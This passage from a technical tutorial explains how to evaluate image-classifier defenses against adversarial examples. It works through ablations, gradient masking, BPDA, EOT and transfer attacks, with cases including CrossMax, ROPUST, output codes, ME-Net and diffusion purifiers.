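The input component shrinks a 32×32 image to 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4, enlarges the copies again, and stacks all four versions into an input with 12 colour channels instead of 3. It also adds random noise, shifts the copies by up to three pixels, and slightly changes their contrast and colour. The second component attaches a linear classifier to each of many layers. Each classifier predicts the class from its layer's values, so one network acts as an ensemble. The third component, CrossMax, combines these predictions into one.

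Fort and Lakshminarayanan based CrossMax on the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. They wanted to stop an attacker from winning by fooling a single predictor very strongly. CrossMax has three steps:

1. From each predictor's scores, subtract that predictor's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives that class.
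3. For each class, take the $k$-th highest score that remains, with $k=3$ when the predictors are layers of one network.

Suppose four predictors score a photograph of a cat, and an attacker has fooled only predictor 4. The scores below are invented and listed in the order cat, dog, truck.

| Predictor | Raw scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, −1, −4 |
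| 2 | 6, 2, 3 | 0, −4, −3 | 0, −3, −3 |
| 3 | 4, 3, −1 | 0, −1, −5 | 0, 0, −5 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 20 | −18, −19, 0 | −18, −18, 0 |

A plain mean of the raw scores gives cat 4.25, dog 2.25 and truck 5.75, so the one fooled predictor makes the answer truck. CrossMax instead takes the third-highest number for each class in the last column, which gives cat 0, dog −3 and truck −4, so the answer is still cat.

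CrossMax therefore helps here, but it also damages the gradient. The combined cat score is 0 whenever at least three predictors rank cat first, so no small change to the image affects it. The combined truck score depends only on predictor 1 and equals that predictor's truck score minus its cat score, $1-5=-4$. If the attacker raises predictor 1's truck score by 1.5, the combined truck score rises by only 1, because predictor 2 now supplies the third-highest number, and the gradient switches to predictor 2. With a mean, every predictor contributes to the gradient at every step.

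CrossMax still has adversarial examples here, and the gradient only makes them hard to find. If the attacker also fools predictor 1, so that it gives scores of 1, 0 and 6, CrossMax returns cat −5, dog −5 and truck −3, and the answer becomes truck.

### The designers' evidence

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their strongest models without adversarial training had robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The best models on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time had 73.71% and 42.67%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized defenses, but did not tune any attack to their own defense.

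They also found that attacks on the model changed images in ways that people could recognise. Following the gradient towards "apple" from a plain gray image produced a picture of an apple, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network produces something like noise. They hypothesised that a model whose adversarial examples look meaningful to people will also be robust.

The case for using intermediate layers was that attacks transferred poorly between layers. Images that fooled the network's last layer hardly affected the predictions of earlier layers, and attacks on early or middle layers mostly affected only nearby layers. But each attack targeted a single layer, so the results don't rule out one change to an image that fools many layers at once, which is what an attacker on the full defense would look for.

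The designers also ablated CrossMax, using a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training. They tested every combination of its two subtractions, and compared taking the second-highest score with taking the mean. The figures are robust accuracy in percent.

| Subtractions applied | Second-highest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.88 | 40.62 |
| Step 1 only | 46.88 | 48.44 |
| Step 2 only | 1.56 | 0.00 |
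| Step 2, then step 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Step 1, then step 2 (CrossMax) | 57.81 | 39.06 |

They reasoned that if CrossMax had been masking gradients, robustness would have collapsed when they replaced it with a mean. Accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06% but did not collapse, so they concluded that masking was unlikely.

This doesn't follow, because every variant kept the random noise and shifts. If the randomness was also masking gradients, it could have kept accuracy high after CrossMax was removed. Each figure in the table comes from a separate attack on the variant it describes, so each is an $A(S,S)$. The designers did not run adversarial examples made against the averaging variant on the full defense. The sample was probably small too. All ten figures are multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 test images and a standard error of about 6 points.

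### Replacing CrossMax with a mean

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, ran the missing test by replacing CrossMax with a mean, making adversarial examples on that simplified pipeline, and trying them on the full defense. They used 100 test images and ten runs. The figures come from the 2025 version, which corrected a bug that had let some changes to the images exceed the limit of 8/255.

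| Attack, each building on the one before | Robust accuracy of the full defense, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD | 54.0% |
| With transfer from the averaging pipeline | 32.6% |
| With EOT | 27.5% |
| With further tuning | 11.3% |

On CIFAR-100, the complete attack reduced robust accuracy from 48% to 14%.

Transfer produced the largest single fall, 21.4 points. With 100 images, the standard error is at most 5 points, so the fall is very unlikely to be chance. The transferred images came from a pipeline with the same trained weights and the same noisy input, which means that CrossMax had been preventing PGD from finding adversarial examples that existed.

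The 5.1 points from EOT are less certain and depend on the order in which the attackers added the improvements. Averaging over the randomness might have gained them more points, or fewer, if they had tried it before transfer. The last 16.2 points came from tuning. An evaluator who had stopped after the successful transfer would have reported almost three times the final figure. By the formula above, AutoAttack's gap on this defense was at least $61.8 - 11.3 = 50.5$ points.

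The table doesn't show how much robustness CrossMax adds, if any. To measure that, an evaluator would need to compare the 11.3% with the averaging pipeline's accuracy under an equally well tuned attack.

Zhang and colleagues also plotted the loss surface, which is the loss at many nearby versions of an image, with the randomness on, off and averaged over many draws. Such plots help identify the sources of masking. Spikes that vanish when the randomness is off come from the random component, while any remaining roughness must come from something deterministic, such as CrossMax. An attack with EOT searches the averaged surface for higher loss. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the randomness and the ensembling method both cause severe gradient masking. Their finding also weakens the argument from recognisable gradients, because a model can produce a convincing apple from a gray image and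 still lose most of its accuracy to a better attack.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, objected that the attackers had tested a quick demonstration model. A stronger version, which used all 54 layers of a larger network, kept more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under correctly limited attacks. That result was preliminary and, like any accuracy measured under specific attacks, is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. It is also compatible with a robust accuracy far below the original 48%, so the dispute is mostly about how much robustness remains.

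Fort also disputes what should count as a successful attack. A lecture audience saw two attacked images with a short list of possible classes and mostly agreed with the fooled model, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. If a permitted change alters what people see, it's odd to blame the classifier for changing its answer. But two images are too few to estimate how many of the attacks worked this way, and the short list made the audience's answers easier to influence.

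### When a simplified pipeline is close enough

Adversarial examples transfer far better from a nearly identical pipeline that shares the full defense's weights than from an independently trained copy. The network that keeps only its largest activations was tested on examples from an independently trained copy, in what its designers called the strongest black-box attack. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, examples from such copies often need much larger perturbations to transfer, so the test gave little reason to trust the defense.

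Shared weights are not enough, though, as Mixup Inference shows. The weights also need to receive similar inputs in both pipelines.

| Change to the full defense | What the shared weights receive | Result on the full defense |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding line disabled in SABRE | Nearly the same values | Accuracy fell from about 90% to 0% |
| Mean instead of CrossMax | The same noisy images | Accuracy fell from 54.0% to 32.6% |
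| Blending removed from Mixup Inference | Whole images instead of 60% blends | Accuracy stayed at 63.4%, though a direct attack reached 43.9% |

CrossMax suits the test well because it comes after all the trained layers. Replacing it changes how the defense combines the predictors' outputs but leaves the predictors unchanged.

The choice of replacement still matters. In the example with four predictors, an attack on the mean of the raw scores could stop once predictor 4 was badly fooled, producing an image that fails against CrossMax. Averaging probabilities would avoid this, because no predictor can give a class a probability above 1. For the same scores, the mean probability is about 0.63 for cat and 0.27 for truck, so the attack would have to continue until it had fooled more of the predictors. An evaluator whose examples fail to transfer should try a second replacement, such as averaging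 probabilities, before concluding that the component adds robustness.

The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends starting from a substitute as similar as possible to the defended model and making examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence. To do this, the attacker continues the attack after the label changes, until the wrong class leads by a wide margin. The full defense has a slightly different decision boundary from the simplified pipeline used as the substitute, so it may correctly classify an image that barely crosses the substitute's boundary.

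Recording the loss on both pipelines during the attack, as Zhang and colleagues did, also helps show whether to run more steps. If both losses rise together, the simplified pipeline is a good proxy for the full defense, and more steps may help. If the loss rises only on the simplified pipeline, the attack is exploiting something that the full defense doesn't share, and more steps are unlikely to help.

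If the transfer fails, the evaluator can make the simplified pipeline more like the full defense, either by using the replacement only for the gradient, as in BPDA, or by weakening the component gradually instead of removing it. For the network that keeps only its largest activations, Tramèr and colleagues ask whether adversarial examples made on a version that keeps more activations would transfer to the original. The evaluator can also start a direct attack on the full defense from the transferred images.

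The same checklist uses transfer attacks to check the direct attack. A white-box attack on the full defense has more information than a transfer attack, so it should succeed more often. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse, with accuracy falling to 32.6% under transfer but only to 54.0% under PGD alone. This is a sign of masking even without a loss plot.

### Two attacks that credit different components

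As in the ablation by Bakiskan and colleagues, a component's apparent value can depend on the attack. Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021), in *ROPUST*, took classifiers that were already adversarially trained, froze their convolutional layers (the ones that extract visual features) and replaced the final classifying layer with a new module. For features $h$, the module computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_3\,|U\,\mathrm{sign}(W_1 h)|^2\big)$$

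Here $W_1$ and $W_3$ are trained weights, the sign function turns the features into binary values, and softmax turns the final scores into probabilities. An optical chip scatters light through a material to multiply the binary values by $U$, a huge fixed matrix of random numbers. Nobody reads out the entries of $U$, and the chip outputs only the squared magnitude of each result. Cappelli and colleagues call this parameter obfuscation.

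Since $U$ is unknown, ordinary backpropagation can't pass through the chip, so $W_1$ was trained with direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error back through a random matrix. The attack used BPDA with another random matrix in place of $U$ and a smooth function in place of the sign.

The ablation removed one component at a time in simulation and used two attacks from AutoAttack. APGD is a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Square is a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack.

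| Component removed | Under APGD | Under Square |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden matrix (the attacker learns $U$) | Large fall in accuracy | No clear effect |
| Feedback alignment, together with the sign function | Large fall | No clear effect |
| Sign function alone | No effect | No clear effect |
| Squaring | No effect | No clear effect |

The hidden matrix and the training method seem to make the defense robust to APGD. Its robustness to Square can't be attributed to any of the new components, because Cappelli and colleagues got the same protection without them by retraining the model's ordinary final layer on unaltered images. They could not explain why this worked.

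For the hidden matrix, the disagreement is what we would expect from masking. Giving the attacker $U$ doesn't change how the model classifies any image, so the same adversarial examples still exist. The bracket with $R$ in the formula at the start is therefore zero, and the whole fall under APGD is due to obstruction. Square doesn't use $U$ or any gradient, so knowing $U$ can't help it.

The evidence on feedback alignment is harder to interpret. Removing it changes the trained weights, so feedback alignment could have made the model more robust, as Cappelli and colleagues believe. But they removed the sign function at the same time, and the benefit appeared only under the attack that needs gradients. Adversarial examples transferred from the original classifier don't resolve the question either, because their success rate barely changed whichever component was removed.

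A gradient-free attack is a useful second opinion in such cases. Uesato and colleagues used one called SPSA, which estimates the slope of the loss by comparing two small changes in opposite directions:

$$g = \frac{L(x+\eta v) - L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}\,v$$

Each entry of $v$ is randomly +1 or −1, $\eta$ is the size of the change, and the attacker averages $g$ over many choices of $v$. The attack measures how the loss changes over a finite distance, so a component that rounds values very finely can't make the estimate zero, though it would make the true derivative zero.

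According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, gradient-based attacks should nearly always beat gradient-free ones, and the evaluator should check this image by image. A gradient-free attack that succeeds on many images where PGD fails is strong evidence of gradient masking. The opposite result is weaker evidence against masking, because randomness also disrupts gradient-free attacks. A defense like Ensemble everything everywhere could resist both kinds of attack for reasons unrelated to robustness.

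Cappelli and colleagues also measured how the protection depends on secrecy. They gave the attacker an imperfect copy of the matrix,

$$U' = \alpha\, U \odot M + (1-\alpha) R$$

where $R$ is an unrelated random matrix, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the mask $M$ keeps only some columns of $U$. The number $\alpha$ sets how accurate the copy is. As $\alpha$ or the share of known columns rose, accuracy under attack dropped sharply, and a rough copy was enough.

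The best algorithms for recovering such a matrix learn to reproduce the chip's outputs, but they can do so with a matrix very different from the real one. The defense therefore stayed more robust than the original classifier. This result is valid under a threat model in which the attacker cannot learn $U$. Under the usual white-box threat model, the figure to report is the accuracy with $U$ revealed.

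## Removing or replacing input and output processing

The steps before and after a classifier are a good place to start an ablation, because an evaluator can usually remove or replace them without retraining anything.

### Output steps that cancel out

Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, borrowed a technique from digital communication. An ordinary ten-class network has one output per class. One version of their defense instead has 32 outputs and assigns each class a codeword, a fixed pattern of 32 values, each +1 or −1. Any two codewords differ in 16 places, so an attacker should have to change many outputs to change the predicted class. Four separate networks produce eight outputs each, which makes the outputs less likely to be wrong at the same time.

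A sigmoid function $\sigma$ (here tanh) squeezes each raw output into the range from −1 to 1. The probability of class $k$ then depends on how well the outputs match its codeword $C_k$:

$$p_k = \frac{\max(\sigma(z)\cdot C_k,\,0)}{\sum_j \max(\sigma(z)\cdot C_j,\,0)}$$

Here $z$ is the list of raw outputs, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up.

On CIFAR-10, this version kept 57.4% accuracy under PGD, against 47.0% for an adversarially trained network. Verma and Swami thought the robustness was genuine, partly because accuracy on MNIST dropped steeply around $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same graph, because accuracy at that point was still nearly 40%. A classifier that sees every digit as the same gray square can get only about 10% right, so the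 attack was missing changes that would have lowered accuracy further.

They found the cause in the code, which took the logarithm of the class scores and passed the result to a softmax. These two steps cancel:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(\log p)_k = \frac{e^{\log p_k}}{\sum_j e^{\log p_j}} = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j} = p_k$$

The predictions are therefore the same with or without them. But the gradient has to pass through the logarithm and then the sigmoid, and the loss adds another logarithm.

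The logistic sigmoid $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ illustrates the damage. Its slope is $s(1-s)$, and the slope of $\log s$ is $1/s$ times that, or $1-s$. A computer multiplies the two factors together, typically using 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits.

| Raw output $z$ | Stored value of $s$ | True slope of $\log s$ | Computed slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
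| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.000000002 | 0 |
| −110 | 0 | 1 | infinity times 0, which is undefined |

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it still works when the slope is as small as 0.000045. But if the slope is exactly zero, it has no sign, and PGD doesn't change the image. Well-trained networks are confident about most images, so an attack is likely to start in the flat region.

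The codewords also create a numerical problem for attacks. Suppose there are four outputs, the codeword for cat is (+1, +1, +1, +1) and the codeword for dog is (+1, −1, +1, −1). In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once the raw output passes about 9. A highly confident cat prediction is then four ones, which gives cat a score of 4 and dog a score of 0. An attack targeting dog therefore starts with a log score of minus infinity.

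Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the logarithm, and replaced the cross-entropy loss with a hinge loss. This loss is the highest wrong score minus the correct score, and its slope doesn't shrink as the network becomes confident. Accuracy fell below 20% at $\varepsilon = 0.031$, about 8/255. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, from five random starting points, and kept any successful adversarial example found along the way. After these 45 runs per image, accuracy was under 5%.

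Most of the fall came when the simplified pipeline and the new loss were introduced together, so the figures don't separate their effects. Removing the sigmoid is also riskier than removing the logarithm. It preserves the sign of every output, but one very large output can now outweigh several small ones and change which codeword is selected, so an image that fools the simplified pipeline may not fool the full defense.

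*Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (Zhang, Tondi and colleagues, 2020) describes a separate attack that supports the result. The attack works directly on the raw outputs, leaving out the sigmoid and the decoding, and repeatedly pushes whichever output agrees least with the target class's codeword. The outputs came from separate networks, and this independence was meant to protect the defense, but it made it easier to change one output while the others hardly moved.

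On CIFAR-10, the attack made the network classify 98.6% of images as a class chosen in advance. A standard attack that used the outputs after the sigmoid and decoding succeeded on 92.6%. On traffic signs, the rates were 93.3% and 42.3%. These attacks search for a small change instead of staying within a fixed limit, so their success rates aren't comparable with the 57.4%. The changes to CIFAR-10 images were still small, typically about 3 colour levels out of 255, compared with about 2.5 for an ordinary network. The codes therefore seem to add a little robustness, but far less than the original figure suggested.

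Output codes are still used as a defense, and *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) proposes learning the codes. An evaluator of any such design should look for logarithms and sigmoids between the raw outputs and the loss before trying anything more complex.

### Input processing that already has a gradient

Deleting a preprocessing step can be a mistake even if its current form is easy to attack. *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) defends against an attacker who can change only a limited number of pixels, but each by any amount. A few frequencies describe most natural images fairly well, which JPEG compression also relies on, but a handful of corrupted pixels spreads across all frequencies.

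The defense tries to separate the two. Let $y$ be the image it receives, $\hat{x}$ its estimate of the clean image's frequencies and $e$ its estimate of the corruption. Starting from zero for both, it repeats

$$\hat{x} \leftarrow \mathrm{keep}_k\big(F(y - e)\big), \qquad e \leftarrow \mathrm{keep}_t\big(y - F^{-1}\hat{x}\big)$$

where $F$ converts an image into frequencies, $F^{-1}$ converts it back, and $\mathrm{keep}_k$ retains the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. For MNIST they kept 40 frequencies. They trained the classifier on images compressed in this way.

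Bafna and colleagues tested the correction step by attacking the classifier without it and then correcting the resulting images. Correction raised accuracy from 0% to 72.8% on MNIST, and from 0% to 85.7% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. In the notation used earlier, with $p$ for the correction step, the accuracies after correction are values of $A(D, D\setminus p)$. They show only that the examples failed to transfer to the full defense. Bafna and colleagues also considered an attacker who accounts for the correction, but thought it unclear how such an attack would work because their defense was non-differentiable.

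The loop was differentiable. It consists of additions, fixed linear transforms and $\mathrm{keep}_k$, the only operation whose differentiability is in doubt. Applied to the list (−3, 2, 1) with $k=2$, $\mathrm{keep}_k$ returns (−3, 2, 0). Raising the 2 to 2.1 raises the corresponding output by the same amount, while raising the 1 to 1.1 changes nothing. Its slope is therefore 1 for entries it keeps and 0 for entries it drops, except at an exact tie, which hardly ever occurs.

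Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack on the whole pipeline without adapting it further. It needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, close to the 15 its inventors had reported for an undefended model. The two figures come from different networks, so the comparison could hide a small benefit, but the original claim of more than 75% accuracy with 55 changed pixels is untenable. Earlier research had found that altering 25 pixels is enough to change which digit a person sees.

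The attack doesn't contradict the theorem Bafna and colleagues proved about their algorithm. The theorem limits how far the recovered image can be from the compressed original, provided the attacker changes few enough pixels. It doesn't guarantee that the classifier gives every image within that distance the same label. Bafna and colleagues acknowledged that some adversarial examples might remain within that distance.

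An evaluator who deleted the correction step during the attack would simply have repeated the designers' experiment and obtained the same reassuring figures.

### A step that needs a stand-in

*ME-Net* (2019) describes a preprocessing step that randomly discards a large share of an image's pixels and fills the gaps by matrix estimation. Matrix estimation treats the image as a table of numbers and fits a simple pattern to the remaining entries. The classifier trains on many such reconstructions of each training image. At test time the defense draws one random mask, reconstructs the image and classifies it.

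Tramèr and colleagues chose this defense partly because its designers had tested it thoroughly, with black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks. Both adaptive attacks had been less effective than ordinary PGD with BPDA, which suggests they weren't well suited to the defense. The table gives results for universal singular value thresholding, a reconstruction method, on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and without adversarial training.

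| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD with BPDA, using the identity for all the preprocessing | 35% |
| The same, with EOT over 40 random masks at every step | 15% |
| The identity for the reconstruction only, with the real gradient through the mask | slightly above 15% |
| Attack on the base classifier alone | not below 10% |

The top row reproduces the designers' own result. They had restarted the attack several times to handle randomness, but each attempt still followed gradients from single masks. Averaging gradients over several masks within each step removed another 20 points.

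Tramèr and colleagues wondered why the averaged attack didn't succeed even more often, so they checked whether the preprocessing was close to the identity. They found that it wasn't, because the reconstruction barely filled the gaps and its output looked much like the masked image. This suggested a more accurate attack that would use the identity only for the reconstruction and pass the gradient through the actual mask. Surprisingly, this attack did slightly worse. One possible reason is that the mask blocks the gradient at every discarded pixel. If it drops half the pixels, only about 20 of the 40 draws give the attacker any information about a given pixel.

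They then removed the preprocessing and attacked the classifier alone, mainly to look for bugs in their own code. They could not push its accuracy below 10%, whereas a network with ordinary training typically falls to about 0% at this limit. The classifier had never trained on adversarial examples, and nothing was left at test time to obstruct the gradient. Its remaining robustness must therefore come from its weights, most likely because it was trained on masked and reconstructed images.

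The preprocessing seems to do much less at test time. The full defense kept 15% accuracy under attack and the classifier alone kept 10%. Part of that 5-point gap may only reflect how hard it is to attack a randomized defense. If this small amount of robustness had come from masking the attacker's change at test time, removing the mask should have reduced accuracy to zero.

This conclusion is tentative because the 10% is an upper bound, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether a stronger attack would lower it. They also noticed that the classifier's gradients formed recognisable shapes, as they do in adversarially trained networks, but the case of Ensemble everything everywhere suggests this is weak evidence. Because the classifier alone was at 10%, they judged that further attacks on the full defense were unlikely to bring its accuracy far below 15%.

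The same attack reduced a version with a different reconstruction method, nuclear-norm minimization, to 13%. That method takes about a second per image on an ordinary processor. With 200 steps and 40 masks per step, attacking one image takes 8,000 reconstructions, or more than two hours if they run one after another. A defense this slow can look robust because few people are willing to attack it properly.

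### A smooth front end that still misleads the attack

ME-Net's preprocessing has no usable derivative, so an evaluator knows to replace it. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier, and this component gives no such indication that it needs replacing. The denoising network consists of standard convolutional layers and a skip connection, which adds the input to those layers' output. Designers normally use skip connections to help gradients flow.

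They froze the classifier and trained only the front end on adversarial examples made with PGD, for at most one pass through the data and with a learning rate of around $10^{-6}$. The trained front end barely altered images and kept the classifier's clean accuracy, but PGD attacks stopped working.

The front end computes $f(x) = x + r(x)$, where $r$ is a small correction. Its derivative is $I + J_r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J_r$ is the derivative of $r$. A small correction can have a large derivative if it varies quickly. As an invented example, suppose colours run from 0 to 1 and $r(x) = 0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$. This changes a colour by at most about a quarter of one of its 255 levels, but the slope of $r$ ranges from −10 to 10, so the slope of $f$ ranges from −9 to 11. PGD would then raise or lower the colour depending on its position on a ripple too small to see.

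Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients of their front end and found no infinite or undefined values and no general collapse towards zero, but the extreme values were one or two orders of magnitude more extreme than in an ordinary network. That fits a rapidly varying correction, though they didn't establish that the front end has exactly this shape. The training procedure may also encourage such a correction, because only the front end could change, and spoiling PGD's gradients reduces the training loss just as well as removing adversarial examples does. Athalye and colleagues mention earlier defenses that learned to make gradients point the wrong way.

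The gradient-free Square attack easily defeated a single model with the front end. Boytsov and colleagues then trained three such models and picked one at random for each query. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images for a ResNet-18 classifier without adversarial training.

| Defense | PGD | Square | PGD that bypasses the front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 0% | 1% | not needed |
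| Front end only | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three only | 2% | 76% | not needed |
| Both | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD, and the random choice disrupts Square, which must compare scores from one query to the next. Both components are needed to block both attacks. With both in place, accuracy was 70% even under AutoAttack's gradient attacks with averaging, followed by Square.

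An ablation using only PGD and Square would be misleading here. Removing either component cuts accuracy from 74% to 2% or less under the stronger of the two attacks, so each would seem indispensable. The interaction term defined earlier would be $74-1-2+0=71$ points, as if the components worked only as a pair. With the bypass included, the full defense has 3% accuracy and the apparent interaction disappears.

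Two ways to bypass the front end rely on $f(x)$ being nearly equal to $x$. One is a form of BPDA that takes the classifier's gradient at the original image $x$ instead of at $f(x)$, where BPDA usually takes it. The other attacks the classifier alone with AutoAttack's versions of PGD and then runs the resulting images through the full defense. Leaving the front end out of the forward pass as well as the backward pass had ruined an attack by Athalye and colleagues, but it works here because the classifier receives almost the same image either way.

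Boytsov and colleagues also tried classifiers adversarially trained at different limits, again choosing among three models at random. All the attacks used $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

| Limit in the classifier's training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy on images made against the classifier alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 80.2% | 45.2% |

The three defenses rank in the opposite order under AutoAttack and under the adaptive attack. Choosing the one with the highest AutoAttack score, 90.8%, would mean choosing the one with the lowest accuracy under the adaptive attack. The margins of error are at most 4.4 points, so chance can't explain the reversal between the top and bottom rows.

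The AutoAttack software prints a warning when it detects randomness, but Boytsov and colleagues found the warning easy to miss. The version of AutoAttack recommended for random defenses contains only gradient attacks, which this front end disables. The researchers added the Square attack themselves.

### When the identity is a bad stand-in

The usual reason for choosing the identity is that $p(x) \approx x$, but what the attack really needs is that a change to the input produces a similar change in the output. This is easy to measure. For a change $\delta$ of the size the attack will use, compute

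$$c = \frac{\big(p(x+\delta) - p(x)\big)\cdot \delta}{\delta\cdot\delta}$$

The identity gives $c=1$, and a component that erases the change gives $c=0$. For the invented ripple above, a change of 8/255 gives a value between about 0.94 and 1.06, so the identity is a good stand-in even though the true derivative is useless. A mask that discards half the pixels gives about 0.5, which is also acceptable because PGD ignores the gradient's size and averaging over masks covers the missing pixels. If the component is random, the evaluator should average its output over many draws before comparing. Taking $\delta$ from an attack on the base classifier is better than using random noise, because a denoiser may treat the two differently.

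The identity is unsuitable when a component changes the form of its input. For example, thermometer encoding, the recoding of colour values mentioned earlier, uses ones and zeros to show which thresholds a value exceeds. Athalye and colleagues replaced each abrupt step on the backward pass with a ramp, $\min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$, where $k/l$ is the threshold. Without adversarial training, a model using the encoding had 50% accuracy under the attack used by the encoding's designers at $\varepsilon = 0.031$, but the attack with the ramp reduced this to 0%.

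Diffusion purifiers typically add noise to an image and then remove it with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. This process partly redraws the picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mapped how several purifiers change a clean image. Blurring filters and JPEG compression returned something close to the original, whereas diffusion purifiers made stronger changes that followed the structure of the picture. Wang and colleagues conclude that this difference is why BPDA with the identity works much less well on diffusion purifiers.

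Those maps show only whether $p(x)$ is close to $x$. A second set is more relevant to the attacker because it shows how $p(x)$ changes when $x$ changes. Wang and colleagues added random noise of ±16/255 to each colour value five times and recorded how the purified image changed. At many locations the output always moved in the same direction, whichever way the noise had pushed the input. An attacker can't control the output by pushing such a pixel up or down, so approximating $p$ with the identity is wrong there, because it assumes that the output moves exactly as the input does.

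Their results show how much using the wrong derivative weakens an attack. Both attacks below made adversarial examples on a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps and averaged over its randomness. One used the identity on the backward pass, and the other used the purifier's real gradient. The figures are the percentages of images that fooled the same classifier behind a different purifier, with $\varepsilon = 4/255$.

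| Purifier under test | Identity | Real gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and Gaussian blur | 81.8 | 96.2 |
| Mean filter | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| JPEG compression | 54.2 | 82.2 |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 64.0 | 91.2 |
| MimicDiffusion (diffusion) | 48.6 | 80.8 |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 15.8 | 63.6 |

The identity attack did worse in every case, and against DiffPure it succeeded only a quarter as often. But the type of purifier only roughly predicts how well the identity works, since it did better against SSNI, a diffusion method, than against JPEG compression. The JPEG figure also doesn't measure how well the identity would work in a direct attack on JPEG, because the attacker made these images using a diffusion purifier. Athalye and colleagues had used the identity successfully to attack JPEG directly.

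Backpropagating through a full diffusion purifier often takes more memory than a graphics card has. A shortened purifier is a better substitute than the identity, provided it cleans the image strongly enough. If the substitute is too weak, the attack can rely on changes that the real purifier removes. When Wang and colleagues made their adversarial examples on a mean filter instead of the three-step diffusion purifier, the attack's success rate against DiffPure fell from 63.6% to 7.4%.

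## Switching off randomness

An evaluator can remove a random component, or leave it running and either tell the attacker which values it will draw or keep those values secret and improve the attack. Researchers have tried all three options on diffusion purifiers and reached opposite conclusions about which part of the defense protects the classifier.

### Fixing the seed, revealing the values, averaging over them

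A program normally computes its random values from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same values. We write $f(x; r)$ for the defense's answer on image $x$ when it draws the values $r$.

| Operation | What the evaluator changes | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the seed | The defense, which now uses the same $r$ on every run | Whether a deterministic version is as robust |
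| Reveal the values | The threat model: the attacker knows the $r$ that the defense will use | How much robustness depends on the attacker not knowing $r$ |
| Average with EOT | Only the attack | How well the random defense resists an attacker who knows how $r$ is distributed |

An evaluator can fix a defense's random seed without revealing the random values to the attacker. People easily confuse the two because a white-box attacker who can run the fixed-seed defense also learns its values. Keeping the seed secret gives a very different result. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) attacked a diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10 with its noise fixed. Accuracy fell to 23.7% when the attack and the final test used the same noise, but was 77.4% when the test used another seed.

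EOT gives the attacker a better gradient but leaves the randomness on, so the defense still draws new values when it classifies the finished image. Liu and Wei therefore describe EOT as a transfer attack. The attacker optimizes the image against an average over many draws, and the image then has to fool a single new draw.

Revealing the values can only help the attacker. Let $c(x; r)$ be 1 if the defense classifies $x$ correctly with the values $r$, and 0 if not. Then for any image

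$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} c(x+\delta; r)\Big] \;\le\; \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[c(x+\delta; r)\big]$$

On the left, the attacker picks the change $\delta$ after seeing $r$, while on the right, the attacker must pick one $\delta$ for all the values $r$ might take.

Knowing the noise pattern can help an attacker even when gradients work perfectly. Suppose a defense picks noise pattern A or B with equal probability. One permitted change to the input fools it under A, another fools it under B, and no change works under both. An attacker who knows the pattern always succeeds, so accuracy is 0%, while one who doesn't know it can succeed only half the time, even with unlimited computing.

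When the defense draws fresh noise on each run, a change to the input that fools it on one run may fail on the next. A fall in accuracy when the evaluator reveals the noise therefore does not prove gradient masking. By contrast, the hidden matrix in ROPUST stayed the same on every run, so revealing it left the set of adversarial examples unchanged.

To match the noise, the evaluator should reset the random generator immediately before every pass through the defense, in both the attack and the final test. A single reset at the start isn't enough, because each pass uses some of the generator's values and the next pass would get different noise. Liu and Wei computed a separate seed for each batch of images and each step of the purifier, so the noise differed between images but stayed the same for each image on every pass.

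### How diffusion purification works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, the defense at the centre of the dispute. It processes an image in three steps:

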